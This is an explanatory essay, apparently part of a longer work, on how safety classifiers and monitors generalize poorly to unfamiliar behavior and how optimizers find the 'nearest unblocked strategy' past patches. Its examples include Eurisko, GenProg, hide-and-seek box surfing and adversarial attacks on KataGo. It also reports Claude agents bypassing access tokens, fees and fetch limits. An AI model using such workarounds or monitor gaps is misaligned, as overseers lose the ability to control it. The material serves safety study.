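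The argument is strongest for an observer that stops learning, such as a fixed safeguard. Learnability guarantees that an observer does better by continuing to watch, but not that it keeps up. Suppose an observer who has seen the first t artifacts has an error of ℓ(t, T) = T − t on artifact T. On artifact 100, someone who has seen none of the earlier artifacts has an error of 100, while someone who has seen all 99 has an error of 1. The error on each new artifact stays at 1 for an observer who keeps watching. If the error is instead ℓ(t, T) = T − t/2, both conditions still hold, but the up-to-date observer has an error of 50.5 on artifact 100, and that error grows with each new artifact. The definition allows either case, so whether updating is enough depends on how fast the overseer learns.

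One example from Hughes and colleagues is closer to the pessimistic version. Human players improved against the Go program AlphaGo by studying its games, but during training it kept finding strategies that beat even people who had studied the earlier ones. People can also stop improving because they forget. Hughes and colleagues describe someone reading increasingly difficult encyclopedia articles. Once their memory is full, they may forget the definition of a derivative before they reach the chain rule, and seeing more history stops helping. A human reviewer of a fast-moving system could have the same problem.

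To cover a behavior, a safeguard also only needs to judge it correctly once it appears, which is easier than predicting it. A surprising behavior may be easy to judge. For example, most people can recognize a crude fraud email when it arrives, even though they couldn't have predicted its wording.

Robot experiments by Römer and colleagues suggest that novelty helps predict failure, but much less than it would if the two were nearly the same thing. They tested their alarms on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, and created unfamiliar situations by changing things like the size of the objects. The robot sometimes succeeded in these situations and sometimes failed in familiar ones. They scored each alarm by averaging the share of failures it caught and the share of successful runs it did not flag, so guessing would score 0.5. The novelty alarm averaged 0.67, ranging from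 0.55 to 0.80 across tasks. A different alarm, which measured how undecided the robot was about its next actions, averaged 0.74, and requiring both alarms to go off raised the score to 0.78.

### Classifiers and unfamiliar harms

Researchers can measure the gap between a safeguard's errors on old and new behavior. They train a safety classifier, a program that labels prompts to a language model as safe or unsafe, once with a certain kind of example and once without, and compare the results.

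Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, removed four randomly chosen risk topics from a small classifier's training data. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of unsafe prompts a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, studied probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Fomin first left out one dataset at a time while keeping others of the same kind, then left out every dataset of that kind. The prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and indirect injections (instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as emails).

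Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes much more narrowly, on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, then tested them on harmful requests from two other collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B with one of the two training sets. In their rows, the "seen" score is accuracy on new examples from the training datasets.

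| Test | Prompts | Measure | Kind seen in training | Kind unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islam and Surdeanu | Copyright violations | F1 | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| | Disinformation | F1 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| | Fraud and illegal activities | F1 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| | Violence | F1 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Fomin | Harmful requests | Accuracy, % | 71.1 | 44.6 |
| | Jailbreaks | Accuracy, % | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| | Indirect injections | Accuracy, % | 62.3 | 61.6 |
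| | Harmless prompts | Accuracy, % | 94.2 | 90.5 |
| Wang and colleagues | HarmBench | Accuracy, % | 99.5 | 29.0 |
| | AdvBench | Accuracy, % | 99.5 | 41.7 |

In six of the eight comparisons by Islam and Surdeanu and by Fomin, removing a whole category from the training data lowered the classifier's score by less than four points. In the other two, which removed harmful requests and copyright, the score fell by about 25 points. This suggests that a good classifier can handle many new kinds of harm, but not all. Fomin's explanation for the first drop is that the two datasets of harmful requests produce similar activations, so removing both left nothing close to them in the training data. Islam and Surdeanu don't explain the drop for copyright. One possible reason is that a request for the text of a novel contains few words that signal danger.

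The probes that Wang and colleagues trained did far worse, and they nearly always erred toward missing harmful requests. Across seven language models and two training sets, they recognized between 0 and 43 percent of the harmful requests from the unfamiliar collections and correctly passed 79 to 95 percent of unfamiliar harmless prompts. Using larger language models did not reliably improve the results.

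To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues made harmful prompts harmless but kept their phrasing, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 percent of these versions. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes stopped flagging most of them. The probes had evidently learned certain trigger words and how the questions in one collection were worded, so they classified requests with different wording as safe.

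Training on more varied data seems to help. Fomin trained a probe on the same language model using most of 18 datasets. It recognized 90.8 percent of AdvBench when that dataset was left out of training, compared with 41.7 percent for the narrowly trained probe. On HarmBench the improvement was smaller, from 29.0 to 42.8 percent. The two studies used different kinds of classifier, so the comparison is only rough.

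Even with varied data, ordinary tests overstated how well the probes worked. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, Fomin's probe ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6 percent of the time. When whole datasets were left out of training, this fell to 91.2 percent, so the rate of wrong rankings rose about twentyfold. Losses were similar or larger with three other language models, and seven standard remedies made little difference. *Latent Undertow* (2026) applied the same method to 29 datasets. The standard deviation of accuracy across left-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 in ordinary tests, and the choice of dataset affected accuracy more than the design of the probe did. A classifier's average score on unfamiliar data is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on the next unfamiliar kind of input.

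Finished products also vary. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared classifiers on public test prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91 percent on the public prompts to 34 percent on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.3 points. Some of the public prompts may have been in the training data, so the higher scores may partly reflect memorization. Other gaps have more to do with what the classifier was designed to catch. In Fomin's tests, Llama Guard, which was built for harmful conversations, caught 97.4 percent of harmful requests but only 27.4 percent of indirect injections. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that classifiers applying Instagram's rules had an average F1 of 0.715 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation, and suggests that some risks are underrepresented.

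Designers can partly control how well a monitor works on unfamiliar behavior. *UniGuard* (2026) trained a small classifier on several formats and policies at once, and on unfamiliar ones it scored an average of 45 F1 points higher than a general-purpose classifier of the same size. The features a monitor uses also matter. In *ActProbe* (2026), a comparison of ways to detect robot failures, monitors that used the hidden states of the robot's control program either missed many more failures or raised many more false alarms when the tasks were unfamiliar. A monitor that used the robot's actions worked almost as well on unfamiliar tasks as on familiar ones.

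In all of these tests, researchers chose the unfamiliar data without looking for the classifier's weak spots. The results are a fair guide to how well the classifier would work against a search that spreads evenly over new kinds of behavior. They are too optimistic for a search that keeps whatever gets past the classifier, because such a search would collect the failures however rare they were. Fomin has the same reservation about attackers who adapt.

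At least one monitor's errors had almost nothing to do with novelty. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors for AI agents with thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 5 percent. On one of its datasets, the monitor caught 71.9 percent of the cases it should have caught overall, and 70.7 percent on 762 requests unlike those it had learned from. Both rates were below the required 80 percent, but they were so similar that the monitor would have missed about the same share of cases as a search moved from familiar to unfamiliar requests.

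## What happens when a strategy is blocked

A search that isn't rewarded for novelty can still end up in the uncovered region if a safeguard blocks its current strategy. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring option, and its designers dislike the result. They subtract points from that option and run the program again. It now picks the runner-up, which may do nearly the same thing and differ mainly in that the penalty doesn't apply to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, describes this problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. The term refers to the option most similar to the forbidden one among those the prohibition doesn't cover.

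### Two rounds of patching

Yudkowsky's example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, giving people drugs becomes an option, and the programmers subtract 100 points for giving anyone heroin. The AI switches to cocaine, and they penalize that too. The table shows how these two penalties affect five of the AI's options, using made-up scores.

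| Option | Original score | After penalizing heroin | After penalizing cocaine too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give people heroin | 95 | −5 | −5 |
| Give people cocaine | 92 | 92 | −8 |
| Pay someone else to give people heroin | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Tell jokes | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Take out the garbage | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Each patch lowers the AI's score by only a few points, from 95 to 92 to 88. The score would have to drop to 40 before the AI went back to telling jokes.

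Three of the five options are harmful, and at the start no penalty covers any of them. A program that picked options at random would choose an uncovered harmful one 60 percent of the time. The first patch would lower this to 40 percent and the second to 20. A program that picks the highest-scoring option chooses an uncovered harmful one 100 percent of the time, before and after these two patches. Only a third patch would change that. Someone who measured progress by counting the penalized harmful options would report that the job was two-thirds done, although this program was no safer than before.

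All of the AI's behavior was monitored when it could only tell jokes and take out the garbage, but none of it was once the drugs came within reach. The strong claim about drift requires this kind of concentration in unmonitored territory, which an even spread does not produce.

To stop such a program, a safeguard has to catch every harmful option that scores higher than the best acceptable one. If it has an independent 90 percent chance of catching each one, it will catch all of them 73 percent of the time when there are three such options, and about half a percent of the time when there are 50. Assuming independence is too pessimistic, since a rule that catches one option will often catch similar ones. Still, a safeguard good enough against random behavior can be nearly useless against a thorough search.

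If similar options have similar scores, the runner-up will usually resemble the winner. Suppose giving heroin scores 95, telling jokes scores 40, and each step away from giving heroin, on some scale of similarity, changes the score by at most 2 points. If the penalty covers everything within 3 steps, an option just outside it scores at least 95 − 2 × 3 = 89. The penalty would have to reach 27.5 steps out before telling jokes could match an option at its edge.

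A high-scoring neighbor may also be harmless. A factory that can no longer use a toxic solvent may switch to a safe one that works almost as well, in which case the ban has worked as intended. The problem arises when the same feature makes an option both high-scoring and harmful, as with the drugs.

### When patches run out

Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold. First, the system must be searching for ways to reach a goal, so that whatever made the blocked option attractive also makes similar options attractive. Second, the domain must be rich, meaning that nobody can list all the relevant similar options. In tic-tac-toe, someone who forbids the center square can check that no other square is equivalent to it, but nobody can check all the alternatives in chemistry. Third, the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value. Chess is too complicated for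 anyone to list the good moves, but a chess program doesn't need endless patches, because its programmers can define checkmate precisely.

In Yudkowsky's story, the programmers keep broadening the penalty to cover first any psychoactive drug given by force, then machines the AI builds to administer drugs, then people it pays to do so, then advertising that persuades people to take drugs voluntarily. The AI goes back to the garbage and all seems well, until it is capable enough to resist further editing and finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates. The quiet periods are misleading because they last only until the AI becomes more capable. Yudkowsky allows that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and never deceived them, but he wouldn't want to rely on that. He would rather give an AI a list of permitted actions than a list of forbidden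 ones.

He also points to people who obey the letter of a law but not its spirit, as banks have sometimes done with rules on how much capital they must hold.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he mostly agreed. But designs that maximize an explicit goal and rule out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties seemed "totally doomed" to him for many reasons, so he didn't expect anyone sensible to build advanced AI that way. He saw the problem as an argument against such designs rather than an obstacle that every design would have to overcome. He wasn't sure that the two of them disagreed.

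Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano disagreed about whether advanced systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options. Christiano had proposed agents that do what a human overseer would approve of, and he thought these agents would not. Yudkowsky bet that they would, once someone worked out the details, because a system can maximize approval too. He offered to add a note to the article saying that the problem comes from maximizing in a rich domain where nobody can specify values exactly.

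Christiano's reply usefully narrows the claim to systems that search hard for high scores, since other systems have little reason to find the option just beyond a penalty. But he was predicting what people would build, and people do patch AI systems. A commenter in the forum discussion *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* mentions chatbots with crude fixes, such as a ban on a particular word. That ban leads to a nearest unblocked strategy only if something in the system still pushes toward what the word was used for.

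The post that opened that discussion proposes a different remedy. A cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. The robot could treat the prohibitions as examples of a general rule against breaking vases, instead of obeying each one separately. The ambitious version would infer a rule against imprisoning small children from rules like "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings". The post leaves open whether this is possible.

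One commenter is optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another answers that the simplest rule can be the wrong one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards is that pressing the button produces them, and an AI that learned this would pursue button presses rather than good behavior. Yudkowsky's article gives a related reason for pessimism. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, and a limited number of examples probably won't trace all of it.

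In tests by Islam and Surdeanu and by Fomin, most classifiers coped well with kinds of harm that were missing from their training data. Learning from examples can therefore block many of the neighboring strategies that a literal patch leaves open. This helps less against a maximizer, which needs only one that remains open.

### What an objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved a related result about objectives that are incomplete from the start. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Every attribute uses some of a limited supply of resources and has a minimum below which it can't fall. The person gives a robot a proxy objective, a score that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L, and increases with each of them. The robot then raises this score as far as it can.

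Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and value the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy. Suppose the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and that none of the four can fall below zero.

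| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps at first. All the harm comes after the halfway point in the table, and the last step is the worst trade-off. It raises the proxy by 0.14 but eliminates all remaining diversity and well-being.

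In this example the loss is limited because nothing can fall below zero. The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. Under that condition, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy must bring true value down to any given level, however low, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns guarantee this if each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value than the last and the amount added shrinks toward zero.

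A safeguard that measures some harms and ignores others has a similar structure. If the search can gain by letting the ignored harms get worse, it will let them get as bad as they can. The proof doesn't involve novelty or an agent that wants to deceive anyone.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that everything competes for the same resources, but good things often increase together. A recommendation system might keep its users longer by making the community more pleasant, which would raise well-being even though the proxy doesn't include it. The theorem also describes the result of complete optimization, whereas real systems usually stop earlier, perhaps near the best point in the table. It doesn't address detection, so it doesn't show that anyone would fail to notice the decline in value.

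Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to make the robot hold constant every attribute missing from the proxy, so that any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard to enforce when the set of missing attributes is large and unknown. The second is for the person to keep revising the proxy so that it always contains the attributes that matter most at that moment. This guarantees improvement for a while if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world little between revisions. If the robot does waste things, the best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in their model, although the person still has to know how much each attribute matters.

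Economists studied the same difficulty with human workers decades earlier. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) compares the design of AI rewards to the principal–agent problem, in which one party sets incentives for another whose actions it can't fully observe. It cites 1991 work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. In the simplest version of their model, a worker divides effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer can't. The worker cares only about the total effort and would willingly do a certain amount without a bonus. Any bonus for the measured task then draws all the effort there, because an hour spent on the other task earns nothing extra. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. A familiar example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who stops teaching anything the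 test leaves out.

The proposed remedy is to weaken the incentive instead of adding more rules. In the recommendation example, this would mean stopping the optimization early.

### Eurisko's fleets

The best-known story about a program and changing rules comes from a war game. In July 1981, players of the science fiction game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, for a tournament in which each designed a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, had never played the game. He entered a fleet he had designed with his program Eurisko and won easily, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

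Eurisko started from descriptions of 146 concepts in the game, such as acceleration and types of weapon. It designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and adjusted its designs and its rules of thumb based on the results. For example, it lowered the value it assigned to energy guns from 500 to 100 after armor easily stopped them in many battles. Eurisko produced the winning fleet after some 10,000 simulated battles over several weeks.

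Most entrants brought about 20 agile, lightly armored ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships while its opponent lost 19 of 20, and its remaining 46 were enough to win. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed vessel so agile that no reasonable enemy ship could hit it. Eurisko got the idea from a simulation in which a lifeboat survived round after round while the ships around it were destroyed.

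Lenat divided credit for the win 60/40 between himself and Eurisko. He ran the program overnight, then encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes in the morning. A participant in the forum discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* suspects that even 40 percent was generous, since Lenat was promoting his software. The post that began the discussion suggests that the win reveals more about the game than about Eurisko, because any program that simulated enough battles might have found a winning fleet. If that is right, Eurisko deserves less fame, but the point about rules is stronger, because the weakness was in the rules and an ordinary search could have found it.

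The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and announced the final version about a week before the tournament. Lenat told Johnson that Eurisko could not have found a winning design in a week the first time, but that it had since learned rules of thumb general enough to apply under the new rules. He won again. The organizers said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time, so he stopped entering. A participant in the forum discussion remembers this as a ban for violating the spirit of the game.

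*TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982) contains a draft of possible rule changes. One proposal would give every attacker a small chance of hitting ships that are otherwise "impossible to hit." Another would let players abandon damaged ships during a battle. A commentator adds in a note that a fleet's agility should depend only on the ships still in its lines or attacking.

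The draft also shows that human players did much the same thing as Eurisko. Some used robot pilots to get around a limit on the number of pilots. Others installed single batteries of many different weapons they didn't intend to fight with, because a damage rule treated single batteries leniently. Housman responded by making the ban on robots more specific and rewriting the damage rule. Both changes are patches in Yudkowsky's sense.

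Accounts of the second fleet disagree. In a popular version, the new rules made the whole fleet's agility important, so Eurisko had damaged ships destroy themselves to avoid slowing down the rest. Housman's draft contains rules that would have made something like this worthwhile, but it doesn't show which rules the organizers adopted. Johnson doesn't mention self-destruction and credits the general rules of thumb. The ship list reproduced in the forum discussion adds up to 96 ships, 75 of them of a single class, so it is probably the 1981 fleet and doesn't settle the matter.

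The difference between the two versions matters because a fleet sinking its own ships to satisfy a rule about agility would clearly show a search finding the gap in a patch, while a program winning again by applying sound general principles to the revised game would only show that it was good at the game. A commenter in the discussion about learning from patches cites Eurisko as a real example of an AI that found nearby unblocked strategies several times, which is plausible but unproven on the available evidence.

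Eurisko's scoring of its own rules is a better-documented example. The program gave each rule of thumb a numerical worth, and rules earned worth by producing valuable concepts. Lenat once noticed that the worth of one new rule kept rising. The rule was finding the most valuable new concepts and entering its own name as their creator. This raised its worth because the program credited whichever rule was listed as the creator, whether or not that rule had produced the concept.

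### Programs that slept

GenProg repairs faulty software by generating many altered versions of a program and keeping those that do well on a set of tests. When the tests limited processor time, some of the resulting programs slept, meaning they paused and used almost no processor time, however long the user had to wait. A limit on total elapsed time would have caught this.

Unlike Eurisko, which Lenat worked with nightly, GenProg had no human judgment guiding it toward this trick, and the programs it altered had no plans. The limit removed the versions that were too busy and kept the idle ones. This is an anecdote, however, so it doesn't show how often GenProg met such a limit by making a program more efficient.

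### AI agents that work around restrictions

Modern AI agents can find substitutes for a blocked strategy within a single task, without generations of selection. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took actions on real websites that the company had not intended. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

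Two of the report's four categories of cases fit the pattern closely. In one, Claude reached data that was supposed to require an access token or a fee. In the other, it used URL shortening services, which replace one web address with another, to get past the limits of its page-fetching tool. The remaining categories are exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The form cases fit less well, since an agent can submit a form it shouldn't even when no restriction blocks it.

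Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal and considers the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported earlier in the year. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

"Most cases" refers to the cases the company found and chose to describe, so it does not show how often Claude works around a restriction when it meets one. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or the share of runs in which the behavior appeared. A review that looks for unintended actions will also tend to leave out runs in which Claude reached a barrier and gave up. Estimating a rate would require counting all the barriers Claude encountered, including those at which it stopped.

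Most of the cases emerged from a review that began in July 2026 with cybersecurity tests and later expanded to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Rijo reports that the company has since switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behavior. The new tools blocked every case in the report. That is encouraging, but the table of drugs shows that blocking known workarounds can achieve little if others remain within reach.

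An agent that improvises a workaround during a task may forget it when the task ends. Training against a monitor can make a workaround permanent, because it can select for behavior the monitor doesn't detect.

### Substitution without novelty

None of these searches needed a reward for novelty. Yudkowsky's AI had the goal of making people happy, the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model maximized a fixed score, and GenProg kept the programs that did well on its tests. Eurisko is a less clear example because it also kept concepts its built-in standards rated interesting, but it judged its fleets by simulated battles. The mechanism requires only optimization and a partial block. Without the block, the search would have stayed with its first choice, and a complete block would have left it no harmful alternative.

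A reward for novelty might even discourage a search from replacing a blocked strategy with the nearest unblocked one. The replacement is close to a strategy the search has already tried, so it gets a low novelty score if the archive records the features they share. Novelty search would favor something further away, whether or not it served the original purpose.

Investigators can use the pattern of a system's unmonitored behavior to distinguish substitution from a search that has merely spread. If the behavior clusters just outside the system's prohibitions and achieves what the prohibited behavior achieved, substitution is the more likely explanation, and removing a novelty bonus will not stop it. If the behavior is scattered and serves no common purpose, the search has probably just spread. This comparison depends on the features used to measure distance. For example, paying someone to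 administer a drug looks very different from administering it oneself if the record includes only who held the syringe.

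## Why rare strategies win in competitive games

In a competition, unmonitored strategies can be more rewarding than other unexplored ones, even if novelty itself earns no reward. Defenders have limited attention and usually focus on the threats they meet most often. A strategy that few opponents use therefore faces a weaker defense, but it loses this advantage as it becomes popular. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. Birds that have learned to look for brown moths, for instance, may overlook the occasional gray one. The gray moths then multiply until the birds learn to look for gray.

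Rarity helps only because defenders respond to common strategies. A strategy may also be rare because it is bad, and most rare strategies probably are bad.

### A patrol game with two sites

Suppose one guard protects two equally valuable sites, A and B. Each night an attacker picks one site, and the attack succeeds if the guard is at the other. Of 100 past attacks, 90 were on A and 10 on B, so the guard matches those frequencies, going to A with 90 percent probability and to B with 10 percent. An attack on A now succeeds 10 percent of the time and an attack on B 90 percent of the time, so the attacker does nine times as well on average by choosing the rare target.

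What happens next depends on how much of the log the guard uses. Suppose the guard uses all of it and attackers always choose the less guarded site. They attack B for the next 80 nights, until the log shows 90 attacks on each site, and about 53 of those 80 attacks succeed. After that, the guard chooses between the sites with nearly even odds, and about half of all attacks succeed. If both sides choose at random with even odds, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

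Now suppose the guard always goes to the site of the previous night's attack. The attackers go to the other site, so every attack succeeds and both sides alternate between A and B forever.

Play settles in one version and cycles in the other, but neither produces a new strategy, because the attackers can only choose between A and B. Now suppose that, after play has settled, an attacker discovers C, a storeroom that nobody had thought to protect. The log contains no attacks on C, so the guard never goes there and any attack there succeeds. As attacks on C enter the log, the guard begins to visit it and eventually spends a third of the nights at each site. But two-thirds of attacks now succeed, up from half before the discovery. With one guard and n equally valuable sites, the success rate is 1 − 1/n, so every new site permanently helps the attackers unless the defenders hire more guards.

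C is better than A only because it is unguarded, so competition pushes attackers toward gaps, as the strong claim about drift requires. But attackers still have to find C, and we can't infer from the game how often a C exists.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

Researchers at OpenAI watched such a list grow in simulated games of hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes the experiment, in which teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played among walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could move, grab objects, and lock them so that only their own team could unlock them. The seekers had to stay still for the first 40 percent of each game. After that, the hiders gained a point at every step if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite score.

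The scoring did not reward agents for using objects or trying something new. They trained by self-play, competing against copies of themselves. Over hundreds of millions of games, the two teams kept finding ways to counter each other's strategies.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place |
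| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Riding on boxes, which they call box surfing, was possible because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move the box too. Agents also exploited other inaccuracies in the simulated physics, and some hiders left the play area, using boxes as shields.

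Box surfing defeated the hiders' existing defenses and violated the designers' assumptions about how objects move. The hiders eventually learned to counter it by locking every box, but the quirk remained in the simulation and the new defense was only partly effective. Their score kept falling after they discovered this defense, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before they had locked all the boxes.

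Baker and colleagues also trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely visited. When the record of past situations included only box positions, these agents moved around and pushed boxes a lot. When it included everything the agents could observe, they moved the boxes much less. Random network distillation, the curiosity bonus based on prediction error, did only slightly better than counting visits. Competition led agents to use the objects without anyone having to choose the right features to record. This suggests that an opponent can drive a search toward useful exploits more effectively than a general reward for novelty. The comparison is indirect because the researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved, not how many flaws the agents found.

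Baker and colleagues think their game probably has no more than these six stages of strategy, and fewer appeared when they varied the layout less between games. The physics quirks were there from the start, and training only revealed them. Other researchers now build agents to look for such bugs.

### Beating KataGo without playing Go well

Go is a harder test of the idea because the defender, KataGo, was far stronger than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to control territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo is a free program that learned the game mainly through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo searches possible continuations, adding them to a tree one position at a time. The number of visits is roughly the number of positions it examines per move, and more visits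 make it stronger but slower.

Self-play should remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because one copy of the program will exploit them against another and training will correct them. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether self-play had removed KataGo's weaknesses. The researchers trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves but could not inspect the network's internal settings. It started from random play, faced successively stronger versions of KataGo, and was rewarded for winning rather than for novelty.

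The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 percent as much computation as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules that KataGo used gave it no points for an area where the adversary still had stones, even hopeless ones. When the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

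They trained another adversary against the patched program, and it found an unrelated weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to connect its stones in a ring, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and often the estimate drops only one move before the capture. This cyclic attack also worked on KataGo without the patch. At 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72 percent of 50 games.

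The same adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, as in rock, paper, scissors. The attack is simple enough for people to learn. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of games against a KataGo program on a public server. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

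The ring, or cyclic group, is a weak spot because it is rare. In the forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, an account of later work on these attacks, KataGo's developer explains that self-play contains too few cyclic groups for the network to learn how to handle them. A comment in *Go has been un-solved* estimates that they originally appeared in far less than a few tenths of a percent of self-play games. The network had learned to defend against the positions common in its training games. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with sample games, notes that the adversary consistently produces these normally very rare groups.

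But being unusual was not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues also tried several odd, hand-written strategies, and none worked well against the patched program, though one won almost half its games as white against the unpatched program.

The adversary also had to beat only one fixed opponent, so the results show how far a search will concentrate on a single opponent's blind spots. A player in an ordinary tournament faces many different opponents and would have less to gain from a trick that any amateur can stop.

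### Stronger defenses and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 percent of its games against that network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the attack.

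In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses more thoroughly. Their results follow those of Wang and colleagues in the table. The number of visits differs between rows, so the win rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

| KataGo version | Defense | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wang and colleagues* | | | | |
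| 2022 network | None | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 network | Ban on early passing | Cyclic | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| May 2023 network | Practice on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| *Tseng and colleagues* | | | | |
| December 2023 network | More practice | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | More practice | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 network | Practice on newer attacks too | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
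| 2022 network, trained further | Nine rounds against adversaries | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| 2022 network, trained further | Nine rounds against adversaries | Separate cyclic adversary | 512 | 81% |
| New program | Different type of network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The first defense, the practice that KataGo's developer had introduced and gradually expanded, protected KataGo from the original adversary but not from new ones. One new adversary used what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position makes that recapture illegal, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives.

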